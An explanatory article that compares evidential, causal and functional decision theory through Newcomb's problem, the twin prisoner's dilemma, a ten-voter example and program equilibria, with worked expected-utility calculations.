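# Decision theory with accurate predictors: functional, causal and evidential agents compared

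## Three ways to weigh a choice that has been predicted

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its main schools agree about most choices but disagree about problems that contain a predictor, which is someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. The predictor has usually acted before the agent chooses, and the choice cannot change the forecast. But an accurate forecast matches the choice, so an agent who chooses differently should expect to find that the predictor acted differently too.

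Three theories differ on how that match should affect the choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what the act causes and holds everything else fixed. Under functional decision theory (FDT), by far the newest of the three, the agent chooses an output for its whole decision procedure, because both the act and an accurate forecast of it depend on that procedure.

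### Credence, utility and the trouble with "if"

All three are theories of expected utility and use credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, which is the result of an act together with a state of the world. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results.

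The online primer *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives the example of a walker who has a credence of 0.2 in rain and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. A dry walk has a utility of 10 without the umbrella and 8 with it, while a wet walk has a utility of −5 without it and 2 with it. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the walker should leave it at home.

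Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the same credence in rain works for both acts. Many other choices need a separate probability for each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who argues that she had better not study for an exam, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. The argument fails here because studying makes passing more likely, so she needs to know the probability of passing both if she studies and if she doesn't.

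The theories disagree only about that "if". The philosopher James Joyce pointed out in 1999 that evidential and causal theorists agree about how to value prospects once the probabilities are in place, but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assign them. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that sets out FDT at length, quotes him on this and presents FDT as another answer to the question of which standpoint to take.

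### Evidence and effect

EDT has the most familiar answer. It reads "the probability of state s if I do a" as an ordinary conditional probability, P(s | a), which is the credence the agent would have in s on learning that she does a. Write u(a, s) for the utility of doing a in state s, and Σ for a sum over all the states. Then the agent should choose the act with the highest value of

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

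Put less formally, she should do whatever she would be happiest to learn that she had done.

This gives the student sensible advice. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. Yudkowsky and Soares give a sharper example, in which an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she simply *were* to take the $1, she would be $99 worse off.

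CDT therefore replaces the conditional probability with a causal one. Causal theorists have several ways of writing it. The most convenient here uses the *do* operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, also adopts:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

To apply it, the agent needs a graph of her situation as well as her credences. Each node in the graph is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. The expression do(Act = a) means that the Act node is set to a by intervention. The agent removes the arrows into that node and recomputes the probabilities of every node downstream of it. All other nodes keep their earlier probabilities.

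A three-node graph with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose half of all students have a good memory, which makes studying more pleasant and also helps them pass the exam, whether or not they study. Nine in ten students with a good memory study, compared with one in ten of the rest. Of those with a good memory, 90% pass if they study and 70% pass if they do not. For the rest, the figures are 50% and 30%. The student cannot tell whether her memory is good. Her graph has arrows from Memory to Study, from Memory to Pass, and from Study to Pass.

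On the evidential reading, learning that she studies would lift her credence in a good memory from 0.5 to 0.9, and learning that she does not would drop it to 0.1. So:

- P(pass | study) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86
- P(pass | not study) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

On the causal reading she cuts the arrow from Memory to Study. Her credence in a good memory stays at 0.5 whichever act she supposes, and only the arrow from Study to Pass carries any change:

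- P(pass | do(study)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- P(pass | do(not study)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

Studying itself raises anyone's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The other 32 points of the gap between the evidential figures come from what studying would reveal about her memory. If passing is worth 100 and the effort of studying subtracts 30, EDT favours studying (56 against 34) and CDT favours not studying (50 against 40).

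Evidential theorists reply, at least in cases like this one, that a student who notices how much she enjoys her books has already learned most of what she could learn about her memory from her choice. Once she knows which kind of memory she has, both formulas give a gap of 20 points, which removes the disagreement. Philosophers have long disputed whether this reply works in general.

Philosophers call a problem Newcomblike when something that matters to the agent correlates with her choice but is not caused by it. The student's problem is an everyday example. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor, and with predictors it is much less obvious that the agent should cut the arrow.

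### A dependence that is not causal

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) describes the original predictor as a being, and you have enormous confidence in its power to predict your choices. So far as you know, it has never been wrong about you, and it has often been right about people like you. Later writers usually specify an accuracy such as 99%. The predictor need not be supernatural, and *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* treats ordinary people as slightly accurate predictors of one another.

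Now suppose that memory plays no part and the student has a tutor instead. Last week the tutor thought through her reasons much as she would, forecast whether she would study, and used that forecast to decide whether to nominate her for a prize. His forecasts are right nine times in ten, and her credence that she will study is 0.5. The graph for this case has four nodes. One is her decision function, the mathematical function that maps her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. Arrows run from it to her Act and to the tutor's Forecast, and from each of those to her Payoff.

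A causal theorist treats the forecast exactly as she treated the memory. When she sets Act by hand, she cuts its link with the decision function and changes Payoff, but leaves Forecast unchanged, with a probability of 0.5 that the tutor expected her to study. This is a natural way to treat a forecast made last week. Functional decision theorists reply that the forecast and the memory correlate with the act in different ways, and that only the memory should be treated this way.

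Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two pocket calculators, on opposite sides of the globe and perhaps of different design, that both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. Neither calculator affects the other; they agree because they are computing the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems *subjunctively depends* on the function they both compute. Subjunctive dependence is the relation between two things that would both be different if one function had a different output, whether or not either causes the other.

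Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if it had shown a different result. Coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours match, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

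Two calculators can agree about a sum even when no shared event explains the agreement. Any two calculators on Earth have a good deal of history in common, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the second one on the far side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. On their account, errors weaken the dependence without eliminating it, as when a cosmic ray disrupts one calculator or a tutor misjudges his student.

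FDT is what results from putting subjunctive dependence where CDT has causal dependence. The agent performs the same surgery on the graph, one node further up:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(decision function = a)) × u(a, s)

Levinstein and Soares summarize this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." When the student supposes that her decision function returns "study", her act and the tutor's forecast of it change together. She asks what would happen if the same rule, given the same inputs, came to a different conclusion, not what would happen if she decided by some other rule.

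The two cases distinguish the theories. Each cell below gives a probability supposing that she studies, followed by the probability supposing that she does not.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a good memory | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The tutor forecast that she would study | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |

FDT gives the same answer as CDT in the memory case and the same answer as EDT in the tutor case. It agrees with CDT about the memory because nobody's memory was formed by working out what she would decide. This combination makes FDT a separate theory, and its defenders claim that it lets an agent earn more than one who follows CDT or EDT.

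The formulas also differ in how they use observations. Under EDT and CDT, an agent who sees something new updates her probabilities and then compares her acts. Under FDT, the observation is one of the inputs to the decision function, and the agent asks what that function should return for *this* input. This distinction makes no difference in the student's case, but it matters a great deal when the agent can see what the predictor has done.

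The drawback of the extra node is that the agent must suppose a function returned something other than its actual output. Mathematics fixes a function's outputs, so this is a counterpossible, a supposition of something impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

### When the choice of rule makes no difference

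The three rules disagree less often in ordinary life than the length of the dispute might suggest. They agree whenever the act causes every correlation between itself and the rest of the world (leaving aside its correlation with the decision function that produced it). In the graph, news of an act can change the agent's credences along forward routes, to the act's effects, and along backward routes, to its causes and whatever else those causes produce. EDT uses both kinds of route, while CDT cuts the backward ones. If the backward routes carried no information about anything the agent cares about, cutting them changes nothing, and P(s | a) equals P(s | do(Act = a)). An FDT agent starts one step further back, at the decision function, but if the only arrow out of that node leads to the act, the decision function affects everything else through the act, and the answer is the same.

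The student example shows this. Suppose half of the students with good memories study, and so do half of the others. Studying is then no evidence about memory. The conditional probability of passing becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 given that she studies and 0.50 given that she does not. These are the same as the earlier causal figures, and FDT also gives them. With passing worth 100 and effort costing 30, all three rules now recommend not studying.

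Textbooks can therefore cover much of decision theory without choosing between CDT and EDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many never discuss the special cases in which the two theories disagree.

### Where the theories came from

Robert Nozick started the argument in 1969 by publishing a problem he credited to the physicist William Newcomb, in which dominance supports one choice and expected utility, computed with conditional probabilities, supports the other. Robert Stalnaker proposed a solution in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed it into a theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. On this theory, a rational agent considers what would happen if she performed each act. Lewis gave his own version in *Causal decision theory* (1981) and argued that the rival versions had more in common than it seemed. FDT has more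 scattered origins. Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners the philosophers David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, along with Gary Drescher, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky's own earlier work. Spohn contributed a non-standard causal theory that reverses the usual causal verdict on Newcomb's problem. Much of the rest grew out of long exchanges between Yudkowsky, Dai and others on the web forum LessWrong. The name became public in March 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, announced a first version of his paper with Levinstein in *New paper* (2017). The longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares followed later that year, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares (2020).

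Few academic decision theorists have adopted FDT, even though it has been defended in a leading journal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives FDT one sentence, CDT is still the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from EDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes refereeing the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a philosophy journal. He thought it made a significant point and asked for major revisions, but the editors rejected it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile blog post from 2026, puts the number of academic decision theorists who hold the theory at zero, after first counting Levinstein and then removing him. A University of Illinois profile of Levinstein lists him as a proponent "on some days".

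## Newcomb's problem: the predictor who fills the box

An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put $1,000,000 in it, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. He has made many such forecasts, and 99% of them were right. The agent knows all this, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

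According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard of the problem at a cocktail party from the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, a friend of both Nozick and Newcomb. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation before he published the 1969 article, and so many philosophers responded that the term "Newcombmania" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

There are four possible outcomes:

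| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But with a predictor this accurate, the agent can expect to end up in the top left or bottom right cell, and the top left pays $999,000 more.

### The three calculations

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the problem with three imaginary agents. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. All three treat a dollar as one unit of utility.

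Eve asks what she should expect on learning what she has done. On learning that she took one box, she would have a credence of 0.99 that it is full. On learning that she took both, she would have a credence of 0.01. So:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Eve takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her first figure, but this is a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

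Carl holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. Let p be his credence that it is full, whatever that credence may be:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than taking one, for every value of p. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells prove the same result for any credences the agent might have. Carl therefore doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is to decide. But he and the predictor can both foresee his reasoning, so p should be close to 0.01. At that value, Carl expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one. He takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

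Fiona gets the same expected values as Eve, but she calculates them by setting the output of her decision function. Her graph resembles the one for the student and the tutor. Whether she sets the output to "one box" or "both boxes", her act follows it and the forecast has a 99% chance of matching. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so Fiona takes one box.

If Eve is already certain that she will take both boxes, she cannot calculate the expected value of one-boxing, because she would have to condition on an event to which she gives probability zero. Two-boxing is then the only act she can evaluate, so she two-boxes. Fiona avoids this problem because she evaluates each act by supposing that her decision procedure outputs it, which she can do however certain she is of the actual output.

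### How accurate the predictor must be

A predictor can be much less accurate than 99% and still give Eve and Fiona a reason to take one box. Let q be his accuracy, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth q × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000, which simplifies to (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. One-boxing has the higher value when

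q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

2q × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000

q > 0.5005

So the threshold is 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss.

| Accuracy | One box, for Eve and Fiona | Both boxes, for Eve and Fiona | Carl's advantage for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | $1,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | $1,000 |
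| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

The threshold is this low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would rise to 75%. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has the higher value as long as the transparent box holds less than $980,000.

An overall success rate can mislead, though. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and a forecaster predicts two-boxing every time. He is right 99% of the time, but he never fills a box, so one-boxers get nothing. Eve and Fiona therefore need to know his accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers separately. One-boxing has the higher expected value when the two rates add up to more than 1.001. This forecaster's rates are 0 and 1, so two-boxing has the higher expected value. Unlike Eve, Fiona also needs to know whether the forecast depends on her decision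 function or on something else about her, such as her eye colour.

### Almost sure that the box is full

Fiona and the predictor can both work out that agents like her take one box. So before she acts, she is about 99% sure that the opaque box holds $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that, if she is that confident, she should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

If Carl shared Fiona's confidence that the box is full (p = 0.99), he would take both boxes, because his formula gives $991,000 for both and $990,000 for one. Fiona cannot use 0.99 for both options, because her confidence comes from expecting her decision function to return "one box". To evaluate taking both, she must suppose that it returns "both boxes". The predictor reasoned about the same function, so under this supposition he probably forecast two-boxing and left the box empty. She therefore values two-boxing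 at $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Fiona's supposition to asking what else would be different if Fermat's last theorem were false. A mathematician would expect elliptic curves, which are closely connected to the theorem, to have different properties. Fiona agrees with Carl that the predictor settled the contents of the box yesterday, and she does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. She disagrees with him only about what else to change when she imagines choosing differently.

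This makes her position consistent, but it does not make the $1,000 disappear. In 99 cases out of 100 the opaque box really is full, and Fiona walks away from another $1,000 that is sitting in plain view. (The choice looks stranger still when both boxes are transparent.)

### The dominance argument

The three formulas cannot settle the dispute, since one-boxers typically reject Carl's and two-boxers typically reject Eve's. Two-boxers have therefore looked for an argument that doesn't mention expected value, and Spencer and Wells set out the standard one. Either the predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box or he didn't. Either way, the agent makes more by taking both boxes, so she should take both. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* expresses this with a single unknown. If the opaque box holds $x, a one-boxer gets $x and a two-boxer gets $x + 1,000.

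The same primer adds a friend who may look inside the opaque box but may not report what she sees. Whether she sees $1,000,000 or nothing, she will want the agent to take both boxes, and the agent can work this out without hearing from her. It is hard to see how not knowing the contents could justify taking only the opaque box, when a friend who knew them would be certain to advise against it.

Dominance arguments can go wrong, as the student's argument against studying did. Spencer and Wells give the example of a moviegoer who parks her car and meets an extortionist. He will leave her windscreen alone if she pays him $10 and smash it if she doesn't, and a new one costs $1,000. Whether or not the windscreen is going to be smashed, she is better off keeping the $10, so refusing to pay dominates paying. But she should obviously pay, because her payment affects whether he smashes the windscreen.

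Two-boxers avoid this mistake by applying dominance only to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. One act *causally dominates* another if it does better in every one of a set of such states that covers all the possibilities. The argument then runs:

1. It is irrational to choose an act that another available act causally dominates.
2. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking one.
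3. So the agent ought to take both boxes.

The restriction is justified because an act that causally dominates another is sure to have the higher *actual value*, which Spencer and Wells define as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose that act. Ordinary dominance does not guarantee this. Suppose the moviegoer refuses to pay and comes back to a broken windscreen. Paying and having a broken windscreen would have been worse, but if she had paid, the windscreen would not have been broken. Now suppose an agent takes one box and finds $1,000,000 inside. If her choice had no influence on the contents, she would have found the same $1,000,000 had she taken both.

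The argument uses no probabilities, so the predictor's record doesn't affect it. The agent only has to prefer more money to less; dollars need not measure utility.

### Does each theory have its own dominance?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whether one option dominates another depends on how an agent imagines the alternatives. Carl compares acts while holding fixed everything his act does not cause, whereas Fiona compares outputs while holding fixed that the forecast nearly always matches the act. By her standard, switching her output from "one box" to "both boxes" leaves her worse off, so two-boxing does not dominate. In their view, the appeal to dominance only restates Carl's way of assessing his options. They liken his comparison to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

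This reply does expose an assumption in the dominance argument, which does not use expected value but still depends on a causal understanding of "if". The definition of actual value contains the phrase "would result if", and Spencer and Wells read it so that supposing a different act leaves the past unchanged. On Fiona's reading, if she took both boxes, the opaque one would probably be empty. She therefore has no reason to grant that causal dominance guarantees a higher actual value, and so no reason to accept the first premise.

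Carl can admit all this and keep taking both boxes. His reading of "if" is how people ordinarily think about a choice whose background is already settled, not something he invented to defend two-boxing. The calculator example may even help him. If a calculator in Paris showed 3159, most people would conclude that it was faulty and that a calculator on the other side of the globe would still show 7336. Carl thinks about his act and the forecast the same way. He can also point out that it is possible to take both boxes when the opaque one is full, since this happens to one two-boxer in a hundred.

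A functional decision theorist can answer that Fiona, in deliberating, is working out what her reasoning should conclude, not what would happen if her hand slipped. A good forecast of her reasoning will match whatever it concludes. This explains why she sets up the supposition as she does, but Carl can say that his conclusion, too, comes a day after the predictor packed the box. The functional theorist's answer therefore defends FDT against the charge that it ignores an obvious rule of rationality, but gives a convinced causal theorist no reason to change sides. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge the theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve, which leads to the old question put to two-boxers, "why ain'cha rich?", and to a separate dispute about what it means to do better.

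Some two-boxers give up causal dominance as well. Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but think the first premise is false, and they support this with a case called The Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The two boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her put all $100 in box B if he expected her to take A, and all of it in A if he expected her to take B. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells hold that she ought to take the envelope, since whichever box she takes will probably be empty. CDT can never recommend this, because the causal expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more.

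They develop such cases into counterexamples to causal dominance, then offer a new argument for two-boxing based on whether actual value can guide the agent. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know how much either option would bring her, but she knows that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more. In The Frustrater she can't tell which box has more money in it. This difference explains why a two-boxer might still take the envelope in The Frustrater. The new argument is unlikely to persuade Fiona, because it also relies on what would result if she took both boxes.

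### A causal argument for one box

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. Two-boxers usually explain why one-boxers end up richer by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn had come to find this answer self-pitying and wrong.

His argument separates the decision from the act. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions that leads the agent to act. He introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device will read her intention at midnight, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she drinks the toxin.

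If the agent leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink. She can foresee this tonight, so she cannot honestly intend to drink. But suppose she decides before midnight, in a way that rules out reconsidering. Her decision then causes both the reading on the device and the drinking. The $10,000 reward outweighs a few hours of sickness, so she should decide to drink, and at noon she does.

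Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent's decision was in place before the forecast and influenced it, the decision is a common cause of the forecast and the act, and all the causal arrows run forward in time. The decision affects the contents of the opaque box, although the act does not, so an agent who weighs the effects of her decision will take one box.

Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a similar graph and reached the opposite conclusion, that even an evidential theorist should take both boxes. In his version, some unknown factor causes the forecast and also influences the decision. An agent who is aware of her own decision can learn nothing more about that factor from her act, so her act is no longer evidence about the forecast. Spencer and Wells describe his view and Spohn's as departures from the usual one, but both views illustrate that neither EDT nor CDT is tied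 to its familiar verdict by definition.

Spohn's account has difficulty with an agent who first hears about the boxes while standing in front of them, because she seems to decide only then, too late to influence the forecast. He suggests that her rationality may have committed her to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation reveals this commitment. People similarly have many settled beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account.

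Spohn's one-boxer also differs from Fiona. His argument requires an earlier state of the agent that caused the forecast, whereas hers requires only a predictor who worked out what her decision function returns. His argument has the advantage of not requiring anyone to suppose something mathematically impossible. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by having the agent add non-causal knowledge to a causal model, which is closer in spirit to Fiona's graph.

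### What philosophers choose

In PhilPapers' latest *Survey Results*, from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one. Most of the others gave a different answer, such as that they were undecided. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or said they did not know the problem well enough to answer.

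Specialists are less evenly divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among 48 decision theorists, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one. Knowing the arguments better may have persuaded them, or the field may attract people who already find causal reasoning natural. The percentages fit both explanations. They also don't show why anyone chose one box, since Eve, Fiona and Spohn would all have given that answer for different reasons.

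## Playing against a copy: the twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's predictor matches the agent's choice by forecasting it. A perfect copy of the agent would match it without forecasting anything, because she would go through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a case of this kind. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect, each cares only about her own money, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The agent's payoff depends on both choices:

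| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The twin faces the same table with the roles reversed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

### How the three agents play

Carl, who follows CDT, holds his twin's choice fixed, just as he held the contents of the opaque box fixed. Defecting is then worth $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever he expects the twin to do, so he defects. His twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

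For Eve and Fiona, the value of each choice depends on r, the chance that the twin's choice matches their own, whichever choice they make. Cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000. These are the formulas for one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, with r in place of the predictor's accuracy, so cooperating is worth more when r is above the same threshold of 50.05%. With a perfect twin, r is 1, and cooperating is worth $1,000,000 against $1,000 for defecting. Eve cooperates because her own cooperation would be excellent evidence of her twin's. Fiona cooperates because she and her twin compute the same decision function, and she prefers what happens if that function returns "cooperate".

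Carl can admit that two Fionas end up richer than two Carls. He also correctly expects his twin to defect, and cooperating with a defector would leave him with nothing.

The argument for cooperating is much older than FDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality".

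### Lewis: two Newcomb problems side by side

The match with Newcomb's problem goes beyond the arithmetic. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles share a structure. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. If she leaves it, the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. These rules produce exactly the payoffs in the table above, and they put each prisoner in the following position:

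1. She can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. She may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She receives the $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves his $1,000.

The first two conditions also hold in Newcomb's problem, but the third differs. There, she receives the $1,000,000 if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her $1,000.

Lewis closes this gap in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all if the money depends on a process whose outcome could have justified one. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of her problem. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is another person in the same situation.

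Another person is usually a poor replica, but the low threshold means that a poor one will do.

If Lewis is right, anyone who takes one box should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and anyone who takes both should defect. Lewis himself would defect, however alike the two prisoners are. He also uses the equivalence to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

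Woodward (2006) rejects the equivalence in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Other critics object that Newcomb's agent knows her predictor is accurate, while an ordinary prisoner may have no idea how her partner thinks. Lewis can accept this. He grants that both conceptions of rationality recommend defecting if the partners are too unlike each other, but he would still call the case a Newcomb problem, though not a puzzling one. His claim is therefore safest for prisoners who have good reason to think they are alike.

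### A player who is only similar

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers two players whose decisions match 80% of the time. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The expected value of cooperating is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, slightly more than the 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 from defecting, so an FDT agent cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the decisions match more than 75% of the time, far above the 50.05% threshold in the million-dollar Newcomb problem.

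As with a predictor's record, a high overall rate of matching is not enough to justify cooperating. If nine people in ten cooperate whoever they are playing, most pairs match, but an agent can infer nothing about her partner's choice from her own, so she should defect.

It is often easier to work with s, the chance that the other player is a copy, and assume that a player who isn't a copy chooses independently. In the million-dollar game, switching from defecting to cooperating always costs Fiona $1,000. If the other player is a copy, he switches too, which brings her $1,000,000. So she cooperates when s × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or when s is above 0.1%. In Topper's game, switching lowers her payoff by 3 and a copy's switch raises it by 6, so she cooperates when s is above 50%.

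Eve and Fiona can disagree about imperfect twins. If two sisters tend to choose alike only because they inherited the same temperament, Eve has a reason to cooperate, but Fiona has one only if the sisters also reach their decisions in a similar way. What makes two procedures the same function is disputed. Against Carl, whose choice doesn't depend on hers, Fiona defects and both get $1,000.

### Ten voters

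The same reasoning also applies to groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who must decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth. She will receive $1,000,000 if she and nine other agents all choose to vote, and nothing otherwise.

Let q be the chance that the other nine all vote. Voting is worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so it is worthwhile when q is above 0.1%. Carl bases q on what he believes the others will do regardless of his choice. If he expects them to stay at home, he stays at home too, and in a group of Carls who all expect this, nobody votes. Fiona asks what q would be if her decision function returned "vote". If she knows that the other nine are FDT agents in the same position, q is close to 1. Voting is then worth about $999,000, and all ten vote.

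This example makes a weaker case against CDT than the twin game does, because not voting doesn't dominate voting. If Carl expects the other nine to vote, he votes too. He would vote even if he thought each of them had an independent 47% chance of voting, since 0.47⁹ is slightly more than 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this exception for groups whose members are already convinced that the rest will vote. So a group of causal agents may all stay home, but CDT doesn't require them to.

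The example also assumes that the voters have the same costs and rewards, and that they have common knowledge that they all follow FDT, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If Fiona knew that one of the ten would stay at home regardless, she would save her $1,000.

Topper applies the argument to real elections, where a voter who decides to stay at home should suppose that the people most like her will do the same. But most voters have never heard of FDT, and they vote out of habit, duty or anger. Supporters of the other side may also reason as she does. If both sides stay at home in equal numbers, her decision not to vote hurts her side less than Topper's argument suggests.

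An agent can also treat her future selves as near copies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen sessions. Carl skips today's, because he doesn't think that going today would make him go next week. Fiona sees next week's decision as the same decision, so she goes.

### Programs that read each other

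Computer programs, unlike people, are easy to copy. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play for her, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's proposal that both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. With the million-dollar payoffs, each player then gets $1,000,000. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1,000. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

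This cooperation is fragile because it requires the two programs to have identical text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds an irrelevant comment to her code. The program behaves as before, but it is no longer a copy, so the two programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues call a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself CliqueBot, and they warn that a population of CliqueBots would amount to a war between incompatible cliques.

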